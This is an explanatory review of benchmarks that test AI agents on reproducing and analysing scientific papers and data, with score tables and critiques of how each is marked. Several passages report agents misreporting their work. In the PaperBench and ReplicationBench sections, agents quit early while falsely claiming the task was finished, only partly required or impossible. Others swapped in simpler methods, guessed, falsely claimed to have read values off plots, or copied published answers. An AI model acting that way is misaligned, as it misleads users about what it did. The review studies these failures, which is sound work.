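For judging how far a PaperBench score would carry over to other papers, the sample size is much closer to the benchmark's 20 papers than to its 8,316 leaves. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is few, but argue that the number is misleading because the benchmark tests thousands of separate requirements. This is only partly convincing, because leaves from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. A script that crashes early can make every execution and result leaf fail at once.

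### The scores of April 2025

Starace and colleagues first tested six models in BasicAgent, a simple scaffold with a terminal, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. Each model had up to 12 hours per paper and three attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%.

In the logs, every model except Claude often stopped early. Some agents said they had finished, and others said they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Many justified stopping by claiming that the instructions required only a partial reproduction. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the task and repeatedly prompts the model to take only the next step. The table gives the average scores in percent.

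| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | – |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

The new scaffold nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's, which reversed their order. It changed both the stopping rule and the prompts, so it isn't clear from the experiment which change hurt Claude. Starace and colleagues suspect the prompts, which seemed to suit OpenAI's models better. They think Claude might have beaten o1 in a version of BasicAgent that only prevented early stopping.

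Results also varied widely between attempts. On one paper, o3-mini in IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend running an agent several times, though few later research teams can afford to.

The overall scores don't show how little of the code worked. The next table breaks the scores down by type of leaf and adds the best human attempts on three of the papers.

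| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Nearly all of the agents' marks came from code that looked right to the judge. Although the instructions allowed up to seven days, the submitted scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which is probably far too short to repeat most of the training the papers describe.

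These figures also suggest that the code leaves carry a little over half of the total weight. GPT-4o earned almost nothing for execution or results, so its overall score of 4.1% must have come almost entirely from the 7.7% it scored on code leaves. The other models' scores are roughly consistent with this estimate. In principle, then, an agent could get about half marks for a repository that never runs.

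### The comparison with people

For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time, logged their hours and had the same instructions and much the same hardware as the agents. After a week, Starace and colleagues graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue for up to three more weeks. One of the four remaining attempts stopped at 24 hours, so the main comparison covers three papers.

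On those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. In an extended 36-hour run, o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. The human scores rose slowly, perhaps because people spent the first hours reading, and overtook o1's after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it.

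The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the human figure is the best of three attempts and the o1 figure is an average over repeated runs. In o1's standard 12-hour runs, taking the best of three attempts on each of the 20 papers instead of the average would raise its score from 24.4% to 29.8%. If the effect was similar on the three papers, it would explain about a third of the 15-point gap. The effect may have been larger for people, whose skills probably differed more than three runs of one model.

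The set-up also favoured the humans because Starace and colleagues gave participants the papers they felt most confident about and let them use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The 41.4% is therefore a score for experts with some AI help. Three papers are also too few to say much about machine learning in general.

The human scores are still useful for judging what a good result is. Even the best attempts earned only 8.9% of the marks for matching results, so 100% is well beyond what an expert can do in 48 hours. The original authors' code would probably not get full marks either. Starace and colleagues found it was often incomplete or buggy, and none of it came with the required script.

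### The cheaper version, Code-Dev

Running o1 for 12 hours on one paper cost about $400 in model fees. At that rate, one pass through all 20 papers cost about $8,000 and three passes would have cost $24,000, excluding the GPUs and the judge.

Starace and colleagues therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. The agent only writes code, which nobody runs, and the judge marks only the code development leaves. This removes the need for a GPU and cuts the cost of marking by about 85%. Starace and colleagues expected that the agent's runs could also be half as long.

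On Code-Dev, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The Code-Dev score is higher because that version leaves out the requirements that agents usually fail. On the code requirements alone in the full benchmark, the same agent scored 43.3%.

A reader might hope to convert one score into the other. For o1, Starace and colleagues fitted the line

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05,

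with both scores as fractions, so 60% on Code-Dev would predict 32% on the full benchmark. But the correlation between the two is only 0.48. Squaring this gives 0.23, so Code-Dev scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. That is surprisingly low, given that the full score includes the same code leaves. Some of the scatter may be the ordinary variation between one attempt and the next. The calculation also covers only o1, and does not show whether Code-Dev would put different models in the right order.

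Many later papers report Code-Dev anyway. *ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a system for turning papers into code, compares Code-Dev scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with scores from other publications. Those publications each used a different model, scaffold and time limit, so the comparison shows little about the scaffolds. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also uses Code-Dev, to save money. Its judge is GPT-4o-mini, which did only slightly better than random marking when Starace and colleagues tested it.

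Other scores come from a subset of the papers. OpenAI uses PaperBench to assess whether a new model could speed up AI research, and publishes the results in system cards, its reports on testing each model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, in December 2025, it used the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of external data and gave the model no web browser. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did better than the company's earlier models. That comparison is fair, but the scores can't be compared directly with those for all 20 papers.

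### Full scores in 2026

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AiScientist on the full benchmark, using all 20 papers. AiScientist is a scaffold in which one agent coordinates several specialists that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. The specialists record their plans, results and failures in shared files, so an agent called in hours later can see what the others have tried.

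*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models, but on only three of the papers. It studied whether agents can work for a requested length of time, so each agent tried each paper three times, with a different requested duration each time, ranging from 5 minutes to 3.3 hours. The scores average short and long attempts, so they probably understate what the models could do in a day.

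All the scores in this table include execution and results.

| Model | Scaffold | Papers | Judge | Time for the agent | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | BasicAgent | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | IterativeAgent | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | BasicAgent | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 22.6 |
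| GLM-5 | IterativeAgent | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 22.4 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20 | GPT-5.4 | up to 24 hours | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3 | GPT-6 Luna | 5 minutes to 3.3 hours | 31.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 3 | GPT-6 Luna | 5 minutes to 3.3 hours | 35.1 (7 of 9 runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 3 | GPT-6 Luna | 5 minutes to 3.3 hours | 40.1 (4 of 9 runs) |

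In the study by Chen and colleagues, the scaffold made a large difference. AiScientist beat the better of the two older scaffolds by 9.9 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 11.2 with GLM-5, a Chinese model. Its score fell by 6.4 points when they removed the shared files. IterativeAgent no longer helped, since it scored about the same as BasicAgent but cost 4 times as much per paper with Gemini 3 Flash and 11 times as much with GLM-5. Stopping too early seems to have been less of a problem for these models than for o1.

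AiScientist with GLM-5 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 in Codex, on average and on 14 of the 20 papers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because both the model and the scaffold differ. Scores still depended heavily on the paper. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored from 8% on a reinforcement-learning paper to 61% on one about statistical inference.

It is hard to judge progress since 2025 from these scores. Using the BasicAgent scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash scored 19% and GLM-5 scored 23% with 24 hours per paper, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 21% with 12 hours. It would be surprising if more than a year of development had made no difference, because scores on CORE-Bench rose steeply over a similar period. The PaperBench scores may be similar because GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than o3-mini, which marked the 2025 submissions. Both judges would have to mark the same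 submissions to separate a change in the agents from a change in the marking.

The scripts' running times are better evidence that agents now do more of the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko stopped each `reproduce.sh` after four hours, and six of the 19 scripts they ran reached that limit, even on a faster GPU than the one Starace and colleagues used. In 2025 the average script finished in 5.5 minutes. A long run doesn't prove that the experiment is right, but it suggests that the newer agents try to run real experiments more often.

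The 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared directly with the 41.4% for the best human attempts, because only four of Astra's nine runs were scored, the judge was different, and the people had 48 hours. Neither of the two 2026 studies reports a score on all 20 papers for a model as recent as Astra or Fable 5.1, so it is still largely unknown how well the strongest agents can rebuild machine-learning papers.

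Running the agents has become much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $12 per paper for AiScientist with GLM-5 and $33 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Marking now costs more than the runs, at about $832 for the 20 papers, and they say this makes the full evaluation difficult to repeat.

### Rebuilding astrophysics papers: ReplicationBench

Machine learning is unusual in that its experiments are themselves programs. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea of rebuilding papers to astrophysics, where most researchers also work mainly on computers and often publish their data. Its 20 papers come from peer-reviewed journals, and the main results of each take less than six hours to compute on a workstation with one GPU. Where a paper depended on a computationally demanding simulation, its authors supplied the intermediate data instead.

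The agent gets the paper's text and data but not the code. Ye and colleagues removed the figures and masked any numbers that would give away the answers. They split the papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the relevant paper's authors. Each task specifies the quantity to compute and explains how to compute it, often in detail.

The tasks' difficulty ratings range from 1 (a few minutes' work for an expert from outside the project) to 9 (several weeks). One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). A moderately difficult task asks for the three most common masses of merging black holes, each with a range of uncertainty. One of the hardest requires the agent to write the core of a program that computes gravitational forces among large numbers of particles, and to measure its error.

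Scoring is much simpler than in PaperBench. Each answer is a number or a set of numbers, and the paper's authors set a tolerance for each one. The agent passes a task only if all its numbers are within tolerance, and its score is the average over papers. This avoids PaperBench's long rubrics and LLM judge. But a nearly correct analysis scores zero on its task, so partial credit comes only from the easier tasks for the same paper. The work also can't be rerun in a clean environment, because the agent submits numbers instead of a program that produces them.

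Ye and colleagues tested seven models in a simple scaffold, with limits of six hours and 5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 22%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 both scored 19%, GPT-5 scored 18%, and OpenAI's o4-mini came last with 14%. Counting the best of several attempts instead of the average raised Sonnet 4.5's score to 39%, so the models could do many tasks some of the time but not reliably.

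These scores look better than the 2025 results on PaperBench, where agents earned almost none of the marks for matching results. The difference is not evidence that astrophysics papers are easier to rebuild than machine-learning papers, because the tasks are not equally hard and most of the models tested on ReplicationBench were newer. ReplicationBench supplies the data, names the quantity to reproduce and includes some tasks that take an expert only minutes.

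Experts who read the logs found that agents often gave up early, as they had in PaperBench, and wrongly blamed limited computing power or an impossible task. The median run lasted 2 minutes for o4-mini and 40 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. Agents also ran out of memory or time, and had trouble reading old file formats.

The errors in method are more worrying for anyone who wants to use such an agent. Agents left out steps that an astrophysicist would know to include, and sometimes deliberately replaced the method in the instructions with a simpler one. Ye and colleagues note that an expert can spot these mistakes but other readers might not, since the agent still returns a plausible number. Some agents submitted a guess, or falsely claimed to have read a value off a plot by eye.

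Ye and colleagues tested how many answers the models could guess or remember by removing their tools for running code and requiring an answer to every task. The models still got between 2% and 8% right. Ye and colleagues don't consider this a concern. The score without tools is a small fraction of the normal score for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but about half for o3, which scored 8% without tools and 16% with them. The two sets of correct answers may not overlap, so this doesn't prove that o3 guessed half its correct answers in the normal runs. But it does mean that a low score on this benchmark is weak evidence that an agent has rebuilt anything.

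The masking was also necessary. When Ye and colleagues left the published values in the text, some agents scored 15 to 20 points higher by copying them, often after failing several times to compute the answer. Claude Code did something similar when Alizadeh and colleagues gave it the published social science papers along with their code and data.

The models in this test all date from 2025, and they used a basic scaffold. Current agents could probably score well above 22%, given how much a better scaffold raised scores on PaperBench.

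## Finding a hypothesis in a dataset: DiscoveryBench

DiscoveryBench gives the agent a dataset and a question and leaves it to decide what to compute, whereas each ReplicationBench task names a quantity and explains how to compute it. The agent answers with a sentence, such as "above 30 °C, growth rises with sugar", which a language model compares with a reference sentence. When the Allen Institute for AI, which helped create the benchmark, tested a wide range of agents in 2025, the best scored only 34 out of 100. Some of the lost points are probably due to the scoring method, though it is hard to say how many.

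### What counts as a hypothesis

Majumder and colleagues define a data-driven hypothesis as a statement about the world that someone can check against a dataset, for example with a statistical test. It has three parts:

- The context limits where the statement holds, as in "for men over the age of 30". If there is no limit, the statement covers the whole dataset.
- The variables are the quantities involved. One is the target, which the hypothesis explains, and the others do the explaining.
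- The relationship is how the variables go together in that context, such as "inversely proportional".

In symbols, h = ψ(c, v, r), where ψ turns the three parts into the sentence "under context c, variables v have relationship r".

A hypothesis can also combine several simpler ones. Suppose a product's popularity rises with age among men under 20 and falls with age among men over 40. These are two sub-hypotheses with different contexts and relationships, and the data support the whole hypothesis only if they support both.

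Hypotheses can build on each other too, because a variable that explains one thing may itself need explaining. In an example from Majumder and colleagues, a galaxy is harder to see if it is far away and if blue light dominates its spectrum. Its colour depends on its size and on how densely its stars are packed. These relationships form a tree, with distance and colour below visibility, and size and density below colour. Visibility and the two variables directly below it form one hypothesis, and colour and the two below it form another. Leaving out colour gives a third, which relates visibility directly to distance, size and density.

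The dataset always contains the variables at the top and bottom of the tree but may lack those in between. For example, an easy task might supply a column for body mass index, while the hard version supplies only height and weight, so the agent has to realise that it needs the index and calculate it. The more such steps lie between the supplied columns and the target, the harder the task. Nobody knows the full tree behind a real dataset, so Majumder and colleagues estimate difficulty by counting the steps in the analysis that leads to the reference answer.

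### Where the tasks come from

The main part of the benchmark has 264 tasks based on published work, 25 for developing agents and 239 for testing them. To build these tasks, Majumder and colleagues started with well-known public data, such as the US National Longitudinal Surveys and a global database of species records, and redid published analyses of those data in Python. A paper based on the surveys took them 15 to 40 person-hours, and the species data took longest. They also searched the public repository Zenodo for papers with code. Of the 785 entries they looked at, more than 85% had no code, had code that was hard to translate into Python, or used data that were not open. They shortlisted 14, and three passed every check.

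The six fields are very unevenly represented. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, a suite of eleven science benchmarks that includes DiscoveryBench, give each field's share of the tasks. The shares correspond to these numbers of test tasks:

| Field | Share (%) | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-science | 41.8 | 100 |
| Sociology | 24.3 | 58 |
| Humanities | 15.9 | 38 |
| Biology | 6.7 | 16 |
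| Engineering | 6.3 | 15 |
| Economics | 5.0 | 12 |

For meta-science, the study of research itself, Majumder and colleagues list only one source, a paper on why effects shrink in large replication projects. About two fifths of an agent's score therefore depends on how well it handles that paper's data. The natural sciences have few tasks because forecasting, simulation and specialised models, such as those for the spread of infections, took too long to replicate, so Majumder and colleagues left them out.

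The question depends on which of a hypothesis's three parts DiscoveryBench hides. For example, one hypothesis is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). If the relationship is hidden, the question is how socioeconomic status affects degree completion for women compared with men. If the variables are hidden, the question might be "What affects women's chances of finishing college more than men's?" The 239 test tasks come from 144 hypotheses, since one hypothesis can produce several tasks.

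The benchmark also has 903 synthetic tasks on 48 topics, from ancient languages to robotics. For these, a language model first invents a hypothesis, then writes formulas that compute each variable from the ones below it in the tree. A program fills the bottom columns with random values, applies the formulas to get the others, and adds noise, missing values and irrelevant columns to distract the agent. Because the formulas generated the data, the makers know which relationship the data contain. They can make a task harder by removing intermediate columns.

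Majumder and colleagues found that agents scored about the same on the real and synthetic tasks, and took this as a sign that the synthetic ones capture the complexity of real work. This is weak evidence, because an agent's two averages could be similar for different reasons, and some agents' averages were not similar. One agent scored 15.4 on the real tasks and 5.7 on the synthetic ones.

### The hypothesis match score

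The LLM judge, a version of GPT-4, splits the agent's hypothesis and the reference into sub-hypotheses and identifies the three parts of each. It then works through these steps:

1. It pairs each of the agent's sub-hypotheses with a reference sub-hypothesis if their contexts mean the same thing. The F1 of this matching is the context score, ctx.
2. For each pair, it compares the two lists of variables, which gives another F1, var.
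3. For each pair, it gives the relationship a mark, rel. This is 100 if the relationships are the same, 50 if the agent's is broader but includes the reference ("positive" instead of "positive and linear"), and 0 otherwise.

If M is the set of matched pairs and |M| is their number, the hypothesis match score (HMS) is

HMS = ctx × (1/|M|) × Σ (var × rel),

where the sum runs over the pairs in M. The score ranges from 0 to 100.

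Take the flasks of bacteria again, and suppose the reference has two parts: above 30 °C, growth rises in a straight line with sugar and with the activity of a certain gene, and below 30 °C, sugar has no effect. The agent answers that growth rises with sugar above 30 °C, and that it is fastest in the first ten hours. One of the agent's two contexts matches one of the two in the reference, so P and R are both 1/2 and ctx is 0.5. In the matched pair, the agent has named two of the three variables and no wrong ones, so P is 1, R is 2/3 and var is 0.8. It has said that growth rises but not that it rises in a straight line, so rel is 50. The score is

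0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20.

Because the parts of the score are multiplied, small errors compound quickly, and a zero for the contexts or the relationship makes the whole score zero. Someone reading the agent's answer might still call it half right. When Majumder and colleagues analysed their best agent's answers, only 44.2% had a context score and a combined variable and relationship score that were both above zero. An average of 16 or 25 therefore combines many complete failures with a smaller number of fairly good answers.

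The judge also has no option for a relationship that is more specific than the reference. The agent's task is to find the most specific hypothesis that the data support, but the judge can choose only "very similar", "similar but more general" or "different". If the reference relationship is "positive" and the agent correctly finds "positive and linear", the mark depends on how the judge interprets the instructions.

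Different analyses can lead to the same hypothesis, so Majumder and colleagues mark only the final hypothesis. An agent can therefore get full marks for a lucky guess. The judge receives descriptions of the columns but not the data, so it can't check whether a hypothesis is true.

### The 2024 results

Majumder and colleagues tested three models: GPT-4o, an early-2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. They ran each model in four scaffolds. CodeGen writes the whole analysis at once, runs it and produces a hypothesis. ReAct alternates between reasoning and short pieces of code. DataVoyager divides the work among a planner, a programmer, an analyst and a critic. Reflexion works like CodeGen but allows up to three attempts and gives the model its match score after each one. They also had each model guess the hypothesis without the data. The table shows the average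 scores on the real tasks.

| Model | Guess without data | CodeGen | ReAct | DataVoyager | Reflexion, told its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.7 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 22.5 |

The paper's headline result is that even the best system, Reflexion with GPT-4o, scores only 25%. But Reflexion saw the score of each failed hypothesis before trying again. If "sugar speeds growth" scores zero, for example, the agent has good reason to try "sugar slows growth" next. A scientist who doesn't know the answer couldn't give this feedback, so the 25% overstates how much the agent could help one. Without the feedback, the best score was 16.3%.

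Llama-3 scored 11.5 without seeing any data, the same as it scored in DataVoyager with the data and only 2 points less than its best score without feedback. Majumder and colleagues included the no-data test to measure how much the models remembered of published work. Memory may partly explain Llama-3's score, but the form of the questions probably helped too. When the hidden part is the relationship, the question already gives the context and the variables. A model can repeat these, guess that the effect is positive, and get at least half marks if the guess is right.

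GPT-4o scored zero because it refused to guess, so its score does not show that it had less knowledge. A fairer baseline would require an answer to every question, as Ye and colleagues did when they took away the agents' tools in ReplicationBench. Still, the test shows that a model that guesses can score around 12 without analysing any data, which is not far below 16.

In 2024, the more elaborate scaffolds ReAct and DataVoyager did not clearly beat CodeGen. Scores depended much more on the kind of analysis a task required. The best agent without feedback scored 55 on tasks that needed a correlation, 18 on summary statistics, and 0 on spatial analysis, ecological modelling and pollen dating. Its scores also dropped sharply when the reference analysis had more than ten steps.

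By field, it scored 25 in economics, 23 in sociology, 7 in engineering and 0 in biology. Majumder and colleagues attribute the low scores in engineering and biology to more advanced statistics, which fits the results by method. But economics, engineering and biology each have only 12 to 16 test tasks, so their scores could depend heavily on which papers the tasks came from.

Majumder and colleagues also gave DataVoyager extra background knowledge for the archaeology tasks. They report that its score rose from 9.9 "with" this knowledge to 17.5 "without" it, but they describe the rise as the effect of adding hints, so the labels are almost certainly swapped. If so, the hints improved the score, and part of the agent's difficulty was not knowing enough archaeology.

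### Scores in AstaBench

In October 2025 Bragg and colleagues published results for many more agents on the 239 test tasks. One was their version of ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Another, Smolagents Coder, is similar but writes every action as Python code. They also ran an updated DataVoyager, which uses GPT-4o to describe plots.

| Model | ReAct | Smolagents Coder | DataVoyager |
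|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 33.7 | – | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 | 30.5 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.9 | 27.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 17.8 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9 | 20.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 24.7 | – |

The best score is about twice the 16.3 reached in 2024, and most of that improvement is probably real. Bragg and colleagues used the same GPT-4 judge as the original study, and GPT-4o in ReAct scored 13.2, close to its earlier 15.4. If the marking had become much more generous, GPT-4o's score should have risen too.

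The order of the top agents means very little. The 95% confidence interval for o3 in ReAct is 33.7 ± 5.1, and eight other agents scored within 5.3 points of it. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Bragg and colleagues calculated the interval from the variation between tasks, and 100 of those tasks share a source. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did no better than GPT-4.1 in ReAct. The planner and critic in DataVoyager again brought no clear gain. Running o3 cost about 4 cents per task in ReAct, compared with 23 cents in DataVoyager.

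A weaker model's score could depend heavily on the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.9 in ReAct and 24.7 in Smolagents Coder. Llama-3 scored well above 1.9 in 2024 by guessing, so the ReAct agent must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Bragg and colleagues note that weaker models often got stuck in loops in ReAct.

Bragg and colleagues conclude that data-driven discovery is still a major unsolved problem. That was a fair conclusion from the scores in 2025, but the models tested are now more than a year old. On CORE-Bench Hard, the top score rose from 51% to 95% within months, after changes to the model and scaffold and corrections to the marking. DiscoveryBench scores might have similar room to rise, or the reference answers and scoring might keep even a good analyst well below 100. Majumder and colleagues did not test human analysts, so nobody knows what a good score would be.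 The AstaBench results also include no run without data, so it is unclear how much of the 34 a modern model could get by guessing.

### Recovering a known finding or making a new one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, object that such benchmarks reward an agent for recovering a known finding. The makers choose a study, build a task around it and compare the agent's answer with the study's result. If the agent finds a different result that is true and well supported by the data, the benchmark has no good way to give it credit.

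DiscoveryBench's match score formula penalises an agent for reporting a sound finding that is not in the reference. If the reference has one sub-hypothesis and the agent finds it exactly, the agent scores 100. If it also reports a second, equally sound finding in a different context, only half of its contexts match, so P is 1/2, R is 1 and ctx is 0.67, and its score falls to 67.

DiscoveryBench gives each question a specific goal and does not aim to test open-ended exploration, so adding an unrelated finding does not make an answer more complete. Majumder and colleagues say they made sure each goal leads to only one answer. This is easy to believe when the hidden part is the relationship, since the data either show a stronger effect for women or they do not. It is harder to guarantee when the hidden part is the context or the variables, because several columns in a large survey might explain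 the same outcome. Agents did worse on both of these question types. Majumder and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possibilities the agent has to search, but another reason may be that some of the answers marked wrong were also true.

The benchmark's makers have described its purpose in different ways. Majumder and colleagues wanted agents to face realistic tasks with unpublished answers, so they included some hypotheses that they came across while redoing the original papers' analyses. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says on its AstaBench site that DiscoveryBench tests how well models "reproduce published findings". The objection still applies to the unpublished hypotheses, because the makers had an answer before the agent began. Including them mainly makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

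### Marking the evidence instead of the answer

TruthInsightBench, from September 2026, attempts to do without a fixed answer. Its 40 tasks come from 40 peer-reviewed studies in ten fields, including physics, chemistry and neuroscience. The agent gets the data, an explanation of the variables and a neutral research goal, but not the source study's identity, findings or methods of analysis. It can report any number of findings.

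Before accepting a study, Yang and colleagues checked that they could reproduce two of its main results from the supplied data alone. They also varied the sample, the method and the definition of what was measured to see how each result changed. An LLM judge marks each of the agent's findings on 29 items covering six qualities. The next table gives the points for each quality and the share that agents earned.

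| Quality | What earns the points | Points | Share earned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence auditability | A traceable path from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81 |
| Robustness | The result survives changes in sample or method | 15 | 9–14 |
| Control testing | Simpler or rival explanations fail | 15 | 11–16 |
| Generalisation | The result also holds in independent data | 10 | 0–0.4 |
| Novelty | The claim adds to earlier literature | 10 | 83–87 |
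| Falsifiability | A stated future test could overturn the claim | 5 | 29–33 |

The agent gets no credit for suggesting a robustness check or control test that it did not run. A null result can score as well as a positive one if the evidence is equally good.

The score for a task is

0.60 S₁ + 0.20 S₂ + yield bonus + reference bonus − penalty,

kept between 0 and 100. S₁ and S₂ are the marks out of 100 for the agent's two best findings. The yield bonus gives up to 10 points for having several findings of reasonable quality, and the reference bonus gives up to 10 for matching the study's two main results. The agent loses 5 points, up to a maximum of 10, for each claim that its own results or a recalculation clearly contradict.

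Suppose an agent's two findings score 60 and 50, and one of them partly matches a result from the study. The findings contribute 36 and 10 points, the yield bonus adds 6 and the reference bonus adds 2.5, for a total of 54.5. If neither finding matched the study, the score would still be 52. This partly answers the objection, since an agent can now earn most of the points for a finding that the original researchers never made.

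Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and two open-source scaffolds, OpenScience and DeepSeek Harness. All four used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their average scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3, and no difference between any two was statistically significant.

A score near 60 overstates the quality of the findings, because about 15 of those points came from bonuses. The two best findings earned only 43 to 45 of the 80 points available for them. The yield bonus can't exceed 10, so the agents must have earned at least about half of the reference bonus, which means they recovered a fair share of the studies' own results without knowing what to look for.

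The agents were good at producing analyses that others could follow but did poorly at testing whether their conclusions were right. They seldom compared a result with a simple baseline, ran the same analysis on data with no signal, or looked for a rival explanation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents lack scientific judgement rather than coding ability.

This may be too strong, because the agents did not see the marking items. An agent that leaves out a control test may be unable to design one, or may not have realised that the task required it. Asking for such tests in the prompt would help to distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark's design also partly explains the near-zero score for generalisation. Some tasks provide only one block of data, and the rules require criteria fixed in advance, but an agent can't easily prove in a single session that it fixed them beforehand.

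One task shows the kind of judgement Yang and colleagues mean. It contains measurements of how long electrons take to leave a molecule after light hits it. The curves have sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from the method used to fill in values between the data points. An analyst could check by trying a different method and seeing whether the spikes remain. The four agents scored between 51 and 60 on this task, but an overall score does not show whether an agent mistook the spikes for a real effect.

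The high marks for novelty also need caution, because the judge compares each claim only with literature from before the original study. An agent therefore gets credit for novelty whether it rediscovers the study's main result or remembers it. The studies date from 2018 to 2024, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen some of them in training.

The results also cover only one mid-range model, run once per task with its extended reasoning switched off. The judge was another language model, and Yang and colleagues had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts. Stronger agents might well run more of the missing checks.

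Without a fixed answer, TruthInsightBench can give a high score to a new claim that nobody has confirmed, because its evidence looks sound to the judge. DiscoveryBench can at least mark an agent wrong for contradicting a result that people have verified. Yang and colleagues say that real confirmation would need new data and independent teams. As a step towards this, they plan two-stage tasks in which the agent must record its claim and the criteria for testing it before it receives the data for the test.

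## Analysing biological data: BixBench and BixBench3

BixBench consists of short questions about biological data. Many of the answers are single numbers, which are easier to mark than DiscoveryBench's sentences. But the number can depend on choices that the question leaves open, such as which samples to exclude, so a wrong answer does not always mean a bad analysis. BixBench3, a successor from August 2026, avoids most of this problem by prescribing the methods. Its tasks also involve much more work, because the agent has to turn a study's raw data into the main data files behind its findings. The best agents reproduce about half of those files.

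### The original questions

Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues built BixBench from units they call capsules. According to *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, each capsule contains a hypothesis or finding, the data, the analysis code, the conclusions, and questions with reference answers. These capsules are unrelated to the CodeOcean capsules in CORE-Bench.

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* gives a typical question: what share of the genes that are differentially expressed in one strain are also differentially expressed in another? A gene is differentially expressed if its activity differs between two conditions by more than chance would easily explain. The agent tests every gene in both strains, compares the resulting lists and returns a percentage, such as 42.5%. In another capsule, the agent sorts genes by whether they gained or lost chemical marks on their RNA and whether their activity rose or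 fell, then tests whether the two changes are related.

Sources differ on the benchmark's size. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* gives 53 scenarios and 296 questions, while *Rethinking the AI Scientist* gives 54 capsules for version 1.5. The Bioinfoysis report gives 61 capsules in its text but 54 in its table, which lists only 205 questions. The makers probably removed questions between versions, so the earliest and latest scores may not be from quite the same test.

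### From 17% to 82%

The first agents did badly. *Speak to a Protein* (Navarro, Torrens-Fontanals and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models of the time scored about 17% when they had to give their own answers. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o scored 21% and a Claude model 25% when the options included "insufficient information". Without that option they scored 33% and 40%, and some of the increase probably came from guessing.

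Scores have since risen substantially. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original benchmark and on Verified-50, a set of 50 tasks that experts reviewed and corrected where necessary.

| System | Original BixBench | Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.9 | – |
| K-Dense Analyst | 34.4 | – |
| BioAgent Deep Research | 48.8 | – |
| Biomni Lab | 52.2 | 88.7 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | – | 65.3 |
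| GPT-5.4 Agent | 73.2 | – |
| GPT Rosalind | 75.1 | – |
| Speak to a Protein, GPT-5.4 | – | 78.5 |
| Bioinfoysis, Kimi-K2.6 | 82.4 | – |

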